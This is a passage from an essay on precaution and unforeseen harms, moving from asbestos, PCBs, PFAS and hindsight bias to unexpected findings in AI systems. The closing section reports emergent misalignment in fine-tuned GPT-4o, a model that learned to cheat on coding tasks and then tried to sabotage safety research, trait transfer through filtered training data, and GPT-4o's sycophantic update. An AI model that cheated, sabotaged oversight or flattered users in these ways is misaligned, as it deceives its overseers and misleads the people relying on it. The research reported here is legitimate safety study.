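The same evidence about BSE could justify one measure and not another. Buying and destroying the sick cattle in 1988 would have cost about £1.5 million, and the crisis eventually cost about £4.2 billion. If the purchase had prevented only 1% of that cost, or £42 million, it would have been worthwhile if the probability that the danger was real was above 3.6%. Slaughtering almost the whole national herd would have cost at least £12 billion, so on financial grounds alone it would not have been worthwhile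 even if the danger had been certain.

Under ignorance, nobody can estimate the probability *p*, because nobody has identified the harm it would refer to. The stand-in properties instead help estimate *H*, the size of the harm. A mistake with a persistent, widespread substance would be large and long-lasting, which is a reason to accept cheap precautions and to be wary of expensive ones.

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that is not there, but often plan studies with a 20% chance of missing one that is. This protects science from false results, but a regulator who follows the same practice treats a missed harm as less serious than a false alarm. Waiting for more research can also become an excuse for inaction. Britain's Swann Committee wrote in 1969 that "the cry for more research should not be allowed to hold up our recommendations" on antibiotics in animal feed.

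In 2013 the European Environment Agency argued that when a harm is irreversible, missing it is worse than raising a false alarm, because a government can lift its restrictions after a false alarm and society has lost only some time. This is a good argument about ozone or PCBs, but delay can also do irreversible harm. If a government had withheld DDT from Naples in 1943 for further tests, some people would have died of typhus. The 2001 editors were more careful and accepted that excessive precaution has its own drawbacks.

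### What the 2013 volume added

The second volume pays more attention to the costs of doing nothing. It describes what it calls "harm expansion", in which a substance turns out to do more kinds of damage, at lower doses, than people first thought. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1951, and later to heart disease and harm to the foetus. Evidence on PCBs grew from failed breeding in eagles to cancer and neurological problems in children. An estimate of the cost of inaction based on the first known harm will probably be too low.

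Part of this pattern may arise because scientists keep studying substances that are already notorious. The agency cites a 2011 survey by Philippe Grandjean and colleagues, who found that the ten most studied substances in environmental health were all metals. About half of the articles on the effects of chemicals over ten years were about established hazards. From 2002 to 2013, the European Union's research programmes spent about 1% as much on the hazards of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology as on developing products from them.

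People who gave early warnings often suffered for it. Employers and opponents banned them from publishing, cut their funding, threatened them with lawsuits, moved them to other work or attacked their character. The agency wanted stronger whistleblower laws, support from scientific societies, and awards for those who turned out to be right.

The agency also asked why companies had failed to respond. One reason is that managers answer to shareholders who want profits soon. Another is that people tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour, often without realising it. A company that has built an expensive plant also wants to recover the money before it changes anything. This account fits the early years of most cases, when the evidence was ambiguous. But it understates the responsibility of Monsanto, which in 1969 ruled out stopping PCB production despite knowing how far the chemicals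 had spread.

The agency's remedies would make harm expensive for those who cause it. Taxes on a product would rise or fall with the evidence against it. Companies would pay into compensation funds or deposit a bond before any harm occurred, so that victims would not wait as long as they did at Minamata, where claims took more than 50 years. A bond is one of the few measures that work before anyone has identified a specific hazard, because a company that must pay for any harm has a reason to look for every kind. But the bond would have to last for decades to cover a disease like mesothelioma.

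### REACH: persistence as a reason to regulate

REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, has applied since 2007 and sets legal tests for two of the stand-in properties, persistence and bioaccumulation. The persistence test uses a substance's half-life, the time it takes for half of the substance to break down. The bioaccumulation test mainly uses the substance's concentration in fish or other aquatic animals divided by its concentration in the surrounding water.

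| Test | Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic | Very persistent and very bioaccumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in fresh water | over 40 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in sea water | over 60 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Concentration in the animal ÷ concentration in water | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
| Evidence that it is toxic | required | not required |

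There are also half-life limits for sediment, and a substance needs to meet only one of the half-life limits. The criteria in the right-hand column put the idea from 2001 into law. If a substance lasts long enough and builds up enough, the EU can list it as "of very high concern" and require companies to apply for permission to use it, even if nobody has shown that it causes harm.

DDT and many PCBs would meet these criteria, but CFCs would not, because they do not build up in fish and the law sets no half-life threshold for air. The criteria suit chemicals like those that had already caused trouble in rivers and seas. The agency's broader list, which includes dispersal, would have been better at identifying CFCs.

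### PFAS, the present test

PFAS raise the same difficulty. All contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry, as the European Commission's *PFAS pollution* explains. Industry has made them since the 1940s for waterproof clothing, non-stick pans, firefighting foam, medical devices and many other products. About 10,000 exist, and more than 1,400 are in production and use, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026).

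The bioaccumulation test would miss many PFAS because they bind to proteins instead of dissolving in fat. Fish quickly get rid of PFOA, which manufacturers used to make non-stick coatings, but people take two to four years to lose half of the PFOA in their blood. Other PFAS hardly build up in animals but travel with groundwater into wells.

Regulators first dealt with PFAS one at a time or in small groups. The European Court of Auditors found that a restriction takes five years on average, and that companies often respond by switching to another PFAS. Makers of non-stick coatings replaced PFOA with a related chemical, GenX, which the EU listed as a substance of very high concern in 2019. At five years per restriction, restricting the 1,400 PFAS in use one by one would take 7,000 years, or 140 years in groups of 50.

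In January 2023 the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed restricting all PFAS together (European Rubber Journal, *Second ECHA committee concludes draft opinion on PFAS restriction*). The proposal excludes only firefighting foams, because the EU restricted PFAS in them separately in October 2025 (ChemLinked). Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency have assessed the plan. The risk committee finished in March 2026 and found existing controls insufficient. According to CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026), the committee treats PFAS as having no safe threshold, so any release counts as potentially harmful.

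The committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, more than five years after the process formally began (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*). In its March draft, it had supported exceptions where no alternative is available yet and the benefits justify continued use. The risk committee wants companies using such exceptions to label consumer products, report what they release and have a plan for limiting emissions (CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*).

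Manufacturers object that a rule like this restricts thousands of substances without evidence that they do harm. Their best example is PTFE, the solid plastic on non-stick pans. Its molecules are too large to enter cells and it reacts with almost nothing, so they see no reason to treat it like PFOA. Hospitals and chip factories also depend on PFAS that are hard to replace.

The first reply is that there is evidence of harm for the PFAS that scientists have studied most. The European Court of Auditors mentions cancer, reduced fertility, higher cholesterol and weaker responses to some vaccines. Most of the others have too little data to judge, although EU law is supposed to keep chemicals without safety data off the market. Companies were responsible for supplying that data, so they can hardly treat its absence as a sign of safety. The second reply is that PFAS build up in the environment as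 long as releases continue, and nobody can collect them again.

These replies are convincing for PFAS that escape into water, but weaker for a solid like PTFE while it coats a pan. However, factories have used and released other PFAS in making PTFE, and burning it as waste can produce more if the fire is not hot enough. Exceptions with emission limits seem reasonable, provided that somebody enforces the limits. A third of EU countries did no targeted checks on the existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025.

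The European Commission now has to draft the law, which is expected in early 2027 (Boursorama, *Polluants éternels*, 2026). Member states will then vote on it.

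## Hindsight and the choice of cases

The European Environment Agency and its critics draw opposite conclusions from the same histories, and both can make predictable mistakes. People who know how a case ended tend to think those involved should have foreseen the harm, and anyone who might have to pay for the damage has a reason to claim that nobody could have. A collection of only disasters also provides little evidence of how often warnings turn out to be right.

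### Fischhoff's experiments

In 2001 the European Environment Agency asked that conclusions about past decisions be based on "the spirit of the times" and not on hindsight. Psychologists have found that people are bad at setting hindsight aside. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the experiments that made hindsight bias a subject of research.

Baruch Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities short descriptions of real events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read about the war and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence presenting one outcome as the true one. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four were told something false.

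| Outcome | Average probability from students who were not told the outcome | Average probability from students who were told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The reported outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. Those who thought the British had won rated the importance of a line about officers learning caution from early defeats at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

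Some of this rise could be reasonable. As Fischhoff points out, someone who has seen two Gurkha victories in four similar wars and hears of another should think such victories more likely. He therefore asked 80 other students, who had also read an outcome, to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He asked 94 more to guess how students who had never learned the outcome would have answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This last task is close to a historian's task of deciding what officials should have foreseen. Knowing the outcome did not justify the students' higher guesses, because the people they were judging did not know it.

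Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, records one success, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found only a very small effect among 431 Brazilians. Both failures looked for a link with depression and reported their results in nearly the same words, so they may describe the same data. The evidence for the bias extends beyond this design, though. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that researchers have found it in many settings, including medical diagnosis and safety engineering.

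The hindsight experiment most relevant to technological harms is about precautions. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. Some students had to decide whether the city should pay an operator to watch for floods in winter. Others heard that the city had not done so, that a flood had followed, and that a bakery owner was suing. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the students without hindsight wanted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of those with hindsight thought the city should have. Some students heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no significant difference. Professional judges are no better, according to a study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges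 Biased by Hindsight*.

Doubling the odds matters most for harms that somebody had already suggested. If a careful adviser in 1988 had put the chance that BSE infects people at 10%, the same adviser might later remember it as 18%. That difference is too small to make a sensible decision look scandalous, and the refusal to buy up sick cattle looks bad at either figure.

When nobody had suggested an effect, the greater danger is that irrelevant facts look like clues in hindsight. Histories of CFCs include Fritz Weigert's 1907 experiment with chlorine and ozone only because of what happened later. The four-date test gives some protection because it requires a dated statement of the effect rather than an opinion about what was obvious. But historians find these statements by searching for warnings that came true. Bernard Laplan's 1948 warning about the latent effects of DES is famous among specialists,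 and nobody has counted the doctors who wrote similar warnings about drugs that proved harmless.

### The plea of ignorance

Failing to prevent a harm is not careless if nobody could have known about it. In product liability cases, lawyers call this the "state of the art" defence, in which the manufacturer argues that nobody could have discovered the danger with the scientific knowledge of the time.

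In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), which covered six cases, the New Jersey Supreme Court did not let asbestos companies use the defence that the danger had been undiscoverable. Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983) explains that the workers had sued under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product does whether or not it was at fault, so it did not matter what the company could have known. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a blog critical of the ruling, objects that the court had no record of what people knew at the time. The ruling is therefore no evidence of whether the danger had really been undiscoverable, because the judges never had to find out.

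The New Jersey Supreme Court soon became more lenient towards drug companies. In *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that discoloured teeth, the manufacturer said nobody had known about this side effect. The court accepted that a drug company could use this as a defence, but required the company to prove it. Asbestos manufacturers still could not use the defence, as a federal court confirmed in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986). European law has allowed a similar defence since 1985, though countries may exclude it.

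Company records show why the burden of proof matters. In 1935, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American asbestos company, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that the less said about asbestos the better. The letter came to light in 1977. In the 1940s, companies paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State and kept the tumours found in mice out of the published results. Grünenthal's handling of nerve damage and Monsanto's 1969 plan for PCBs fit the same pattern.

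A company can lie about one harm from a product without knowing about another. These papers rule out a claim of ignorance about asbestosis and weaken one about lung cancer, but they do not affect such a claim about mesothelioma, because neither the letter nor the mouse results concerned it.

Strict liability avoids both errors, since a court does not have to decide what anyone should have foreseen. But companies sometimes have to pay for harms they could not have prevented.

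### Sorting the harms

The table gives the delays between the four dates for each harm. It sorts the harms by how long evidence and action took once someone had stated the effect:

- If evidence and action each followed within five years, the main obstacle was ignorance, and the harm counts as unconceived.
- If good evidence took more than five years, it counts as conceived but discounted.
- If action took more than five years after good evidence, it counts as known but ignored.

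| Harm | Years until someone stated it | Further years until good evidence | Further years until effective action | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: limb injuries | 4 | under 1 | under 1 | Unconceived |
| DDT: thin eggshells | 22 | 3 | 2 | Unconceived |
| CFCs: Antarctic ozone hole | over 35 | 2 | 0 | Unconceived |
| DES: vaginal cancer | 24 | under 1 | under 1 | Unconceived |
| TBT on small boats: imposex | about 10 | 5 | 1 | Unconceived |
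| CFCs: worldwide ozone loss | over 25 | 14 | action came first | Discounted |
| DES: damage to the reproductive system | 1 | over 20 | action came first | Discounted |
| BSE: disease in people | about 15, from its likely origin | 10 | under 1 | Discounted |
| Asbestos: asbestosis | 19 | 32 | 68 | Discounted, then ignored |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma | 80 | 1 | 38 | Ignored |
| DDT: deaths through the food chain | 13 | 2 | 12 | Ignored |
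| PCBs: disease in workers | 7 | 1 | 42 | Ignored |
| PCBs: build-up in wildlife | 37 | 3 | 10 | Ignored |
| TBT on large ships: imposex | about 10 | 5 | 22 | Ignored |

The years for asbestos run from 1879 to the British ban. Those for TBT on small boats end with the British rules of 1987, and those for DES end with the American warning of 1971.

Five of the eight cases appear in more than one category, so we can only ask whether a particular harm was foreseeable, not whether DDT or DES was. Governments acted quickly on most of the unconceived harms once somebody had described them. The long delays mostly involved harms that people understood early, that injured workers or wildlife, and that came from products with large markets.

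The five-year limit is arbitrary, and a few entries are debatable. "Discounted" is too harsh a label for the United States, which banned CFC aerosols four years after Molina and Rowland's paper. It is too mild for Grünenthal, which ignored nerve damage from its drug for about two of the four years the drug was on sale. For mesothelioma and PCBs in wildlife, "ignored" describes only the avoidable delay, which followed decades in which nobody had thought of either harm.

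### "Cancer" or "mesothelioma"

The dates also depend on how broadly one describes the effect. For asbestos the difference is more than half a century.

| Description | First stated | Good evidence | Years of ignorance since 1879 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust injures the lungs | 1898 | 1930 | 19 |
| Asbestos causes cancer | 1932 | 1955 | 53 |
| Asbestos causes mesothelioma | 1952 or 1959 | 1960 | 73 or 80 |

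A lawyer for the victims will naturally choose the broadest description of the harm, and a lawyer for the company the narrowest. The harm from thalidomide, for example, can be described as "drugs can malform a foetus" or "this drug shortens limbs", and the harm from DDT as "birds fail to breed" or "eggshells are thin".

One way to choose between the broad and narrow descriptions is to ask whether the precautions people would have taken against the broader danger would have prevented the narrower one. By that test, a factory owner who ignored asbestosis deserves some blame for mesothelioma too, because less dust would have reduced both. The broad description is fair to thalidomide's makers only if the obvious animal tests would have included rabbits. It is unfair to the makers of PCBs, because protecting the workers would not have helped the seals.

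### The search for false alarms

All 14 cases in the 2001 volume are what the European Environment Agency calls "false negatives", hazards that governments wrongly treated as harmless. The editors also looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to submit some. The representatives pointed to *Facts versus Fears*, an American publication with about 25 examples. The editors asked for write-ups of the strongest half-dozen, but the representatives declined.

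Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues then searched systematically for false alarms and published the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner presented these results in the agency's 2013 volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The 2007 team collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works critical of environmental scares. They confirmed a case only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. For the science, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles.

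| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Harmless in one respect but not in others | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three confirmed cases are food irradiation, swine flu and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population after a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers, one of whom died. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some died from side effects, and the epidemic never came. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the blight to return severely. Swine flu and the blight are diseases rather than technologies, so the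 search found only two products that regulators had wrongly restricted, saccharin and irradiated food. The evidence against saccharin was bladder cancer in rats, which seems to depend on a mechanism people do not share.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The strongest published criticism came from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that Hansen and Tickner had counted risks as real on weak grounds. He said they had, for example, treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as causes. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent hazard as real. Hansen and Tickner admit that their sorting of the cases is partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat it.

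The 32 undecided cases matter at least as much. Without them, 4 of the 32 cases classed as either real or false were false alarms, or about 13%. If governments had acted on all the undecided cases and half eventually proved harmless, 20 of 64 would be false alarms, or 31%. At least one undecided case now looks more likely to be harmless, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

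The definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. When a 1998 paper linked the MMR vaccine to autism, no government restricted the vaccine, but many British parents refused it. The Scientific Alliance, a British group sceptical of environmental regulation, makes this objection in a review published by Cambridge Network. The objection is right, although the group wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner considered the link between MMR and autism still an open question.

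The critics also chose the 88 cases themselves, rather than drawing them at random from everything governments have restricted. The study is good evidence that the critics exaggerated, but it cannot show how often precaution goes wrong. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that false alarms are rare partly because regulators already demand a lot of evidence before they act. If so, a more precautionary rule would produce more false alarms.

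### What a collection of disasters leaves out

An invented example shows why the number of false alarms matters so much. Suppose industry introduces 1,000 technologies, 20 of them seriously harmful, and a rule based on early warnings flags 70% of the harmful ones and 30% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Not seriously harmful | 294 | 686 | 980 |
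| Total | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

The rule flags 308 technologies, of which 14, or 4.5%, are harmful. A historian who studies only the 20 disasters sees only the top row. Because most of the disasters had early warnings, the historian may conclude that early warnings are reliable, although more than 95% of the technologies with warnings were harmless. If the rule had flagged only 3% of the harmless technologies, about a third of the flagged ones would have been harmful, but the top row would be the same. Doctors know this problem from screening for rare diseases, and *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive* (Greiner, 2023) compares regulators' mistakes with errors in diagnostic tests.

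Even a rule this poor has some value, because it raises the estimated probability of harm from 2% to 4.5%. That justifies any precaution that costs less than 4.5% of the damage it would prevent. Extra testing or monitoring would often cost less than that, while a ban would usually cost more.

The agency's collection can show that technologies cause harms nobody had conceived of, since one clear example is enough. It can also show how delays arise and what share of known disasters a particular warning sign would have caught. It cannot show what share of new technologies are harmful, or how often a warning sign appears on a harmless one. To estimate those rates, somebody would have to take a random sample of, say, the industrial chemicals introduced in 1950 and look up the early warnings about each.

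The collection also contains no harms that are still undiscovered, because the editors picked hazards that people now understand well. It has few successes, because a precaution that works leaves no disaster to write about. The editors mention the "millennium bug" as a possible false alarm. Few computers failed on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing them, so one cannot tell from the low number of failures alone whether the repairs were necessary.

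### The critics of precaution

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, was the best-known critic of this kind of history. In *But Is It True?* (1995) he reviewed the research behind several environmental scares and concluded that most had little basis. He also thought that societies become safer mainly by trying things, noticing mistakes and growing rich enough to repair them, and that stopping a technology in advance therefore forgoes safety gains that are hard to see.

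Hansen and Tickner checked several of Wildavsky's examples, including his claim that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 US government assessment found no known damage in most forests, but it did find damage in high-altitude spruce and fir forests. Wildavsky was therefore right about most forests but wrong to dismiss the problem. His argument for trial and error works well for mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but poorly for PCBs or mesothelioma, where the harm takes decades to appear and nobody can undo it.

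The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the more basic objection that regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids taking risks would also forbid precautions. He argues that people fail to notice this because they think only of the dangers that come easily to mind. The objection has some force against the agency's volumes, since someone who has read 34 accounts of harm will easily imagine another, and nobody can write a case history of a medicine that was never developed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings*, a friendly review, likewise observes that every decision prevents benefits and harms that would have gone to other people.

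Regulators can sometimes deal with both risks at once. Nitrites in bacon prevent botulism but can form cancer-causing compounds. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted amount instead of banning them, and required an additive such as vitamin C, which blocks the reaction. Where no such compromise exists, regulators have to weigh missing a real danger against acting on a false one. *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?* (Persson, 2016) defends extra precaution when the first mistake would be worse, and when the damage would be severe and irreversible. Sunstein accepts something similar for catastrophes, so the disagreement is mostly about which hazards qualify.

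Reviewers have also questioned individual cases. R. L. Maynard, reviewing the 2001 volume for a medical journal, thought people clearly should have listened sooner in some of them, but found others, including PCBs and hormones in beef, more controversial. The Scientific Alliance accepted that the deaths from asbestos and BSE were avoidable in hindsight, but thought some of the eventual bans went too far. Its example is old ceiling coatings that contain very little asbestos, which householders must remove as if they were loose fibre. This is a reasonable complaint about the rules, but it doesn't change the history of the warnings.

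### Does a record of surprises justify expecting more?

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford examines the same kind of inference in the history of science. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they can think of. This works only if the true theory is among those they have thought of, and Stanford argues that it often has not been. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity without considering possibilities that later biologists accepted, although the evidence of the time supported those possibilities too. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably also missing serious alternatives to their most fundamental theories.

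A safety assessment can fail in the same way, because toxicologists can rule out only the harms they have thought of. This happened with CFCs in 1930.

One objection is that scientists have improved. There are far more of them than in Darwin's day, they have better instruments, and chemists now routinely check new refrigerants for effects on ozone. Stanford replies that modern science may be worse at imagining alternatives, because researchers depend on grants and on the approval of colleagues who share their assumptions. The objection is right about kinds of technological harm that have occurred before. Companies now test drugs on pregnant animals and look for endocrine disruptors. But each of these tests followed a disaster of the kind it detects, so they are weak evidence that scientists have become better at foreseeing new kinds of harm.

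Another objection is again about base rates. In 2004 the philosophers P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender criticised the older argument that current theories are probably false because so many past ones were. They pointed out that nobody knows what share of all theories are true, and that a list of striking failures cannot be used to estimate it. Similarly, the eight cases cannot be used to estimate how often technologies cause serious unconceived harms. The European Environment Agency said in 2013 that about 100,000 chemicals were in commercial use. If ten of these had caused such harms, the rate would be one in 10,000. The true rate could be much higher, because researchers have studied most of the others very little.

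The record therefore supports the expectation that some new technologies will cause unforeseen harm better than it supports expecting such harm from any particular one. Suppose each new technology has a 1% chance of a serious harm that nobody has thought of. Any one of them probably has no such harm, but among 100 unrelated technologies, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A government can reasonably expect more surprises, and pay for monitoring and research to catch them, without having any reason to suspect a particular product.

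Hindsight bias makes this expectation harder to keep. People who look back on a surprise tend to feel that it was predictable, so they remember fewer surprises than there were. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff warns that, in the extreme, seeing no surprises in the past can lead to many in the future.

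## Unexpected effects found in AI systems, 2025–2026

Asking people what they expect before they learn a result helps guard against hindsight bias. Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, did this in early 2025 with a strange finding about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before publishing, it gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers did not expect the real ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from mid-2026, the group's director says he knows of no theory that had predicted the finding. He calls the survey "little", but few of the older cases have anything like it.

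### Bad code and malicious answers

Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Customers and researchers can then fine-tune the model by training it a little more on a small set of examples. They normally expect fine-tuning to change how the model does one task and little else.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an unmentioned security flaw. When asked to rate the security of its code out of 100, the fine-tuned model gave 15, as expected. It also gave itself only 40 for alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values, so the researchers asked it some ordinary questions. Some of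 the answers praised Nazis, recommended enslaving humanity or suggested dangerous cures for boredom.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on sloppy code gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley, one of the researchers, called the discovery "totally accidental", and the group named the effect emergent misalignment.

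The group then varied the examples. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and the effect mostly disappeared when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Evans's tentative explanation is that the model has learned from internet text to imitate many kinds of character. A character who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is more likely to be malicious in general than malicious only when programming.

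Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that was linked to villainous characters. Strengthening this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer. When a model had become misaligned through training on insecure code, further training on 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

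Researchers still disagree about the cause and the size of the effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the measured rate depends on the questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. *Position* (2026), which criticizes this research, describes models fine-tuned only on examples of bad taste. Of their 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another group's test with insecure code. Either harmless data can also cause the effect, or the usual test measures something other than malice. But a general fault in the test is unlikely to explain everything, because Domingues and colleagues found almost no increase in misalignment when they trained models on the same questions with good answers.

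These experiments were artificial, but Evans describes two cases closer to ordinary practice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model on programming tasks that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and then tried to sabotage safety research. Anthropic also keeps versions of its models, not released to the public, that answer dangerous questions so that staff can measure what the models can do. Some of these versions turned out to be mildly misaligned, which nobody had intended.

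Whether anyone foresaw emergent misalignment depends on how broadly it is described, as it did with asbestos and cancer. Researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning a model, even on harmless examples, can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. But nobody seems to have predicted that a fine-tuned model would volunteer malicious advice to a bored user who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

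### Traits passed on through numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a liking for owls and had it continue thousands of sequences of random numbers. They removed any numbers that might have a connection with owls, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then favoured owls about 60% of the time.

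The effect disappeared when the two models came from different companies, so the numbers did not contain a code for "owl" that any model could read. Evans's intuition is that giving a model a preference for owls slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training an identical model to produce those numbers would then push its internal settings the same way, giving it the preference too. The group found the same effect in tiny networks that recognise handwriting.

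Nobody seems to have suggested this effect before. It could matter because companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, and may rely on filters to remove undesirable content. Google DeepMind found that one of its Gemini models had passed on to another model a habit of denying that the year was 2026, although researchers had filtered out examples of the habit. The two models did not share an origin, so Evans suspects that the training text contained subtle clues the filter missed.

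The effect also seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. One of their models named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it did so up to 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, but only about 13% of the time without it. When they retrained the whole model instead of an add-on, the effect disappeared.

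OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether this also holds for OpenAI's models, where Cloud's group had reliably found the effect. Subliminal learning is a surprising effect, but nobody has shown that it has harmed anyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

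OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. In one stage of training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

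As an invented example, suppose an honest answer gets 9 out of 10 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall (8.0 to 6.6) if quality counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher (7.5 to 6.5) if quality and approval count equally.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial mostly measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and decided to trust the users' response.

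OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's rules for its models discouraged it, so OpenAI had already conceived of this effect. But it had underestimated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, an unplanned use of the kind Gee calls indeterminacy. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its launch checks.

### Delusions and self-harm

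ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, as *The Parallel Consultation* recounts. He has since heard from many users and, above all, their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

Two studies of medical records give the best available figures. Østergaard's team searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients with mental illness (Fortune, 2026). The notes of 126 patients mentioned chatbots (PsyPost). The researchers judged that chatbot use might have done harm in 38 cases, 11 of which involved worsening delusions.

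The second study, published in October 2026, covered 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026)). According to Lee (2026), in the Korean article *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, the researchers judged that chatbots had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013%. In 18 of them, the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas the patient already had, and in three it had set off symptoms in someone who had none. The Danish figure for worse delusions was 11 in 54,000, or about 0.02%. Both figures are probably too low, because doctors who do not ask about chatbot use will not record it.

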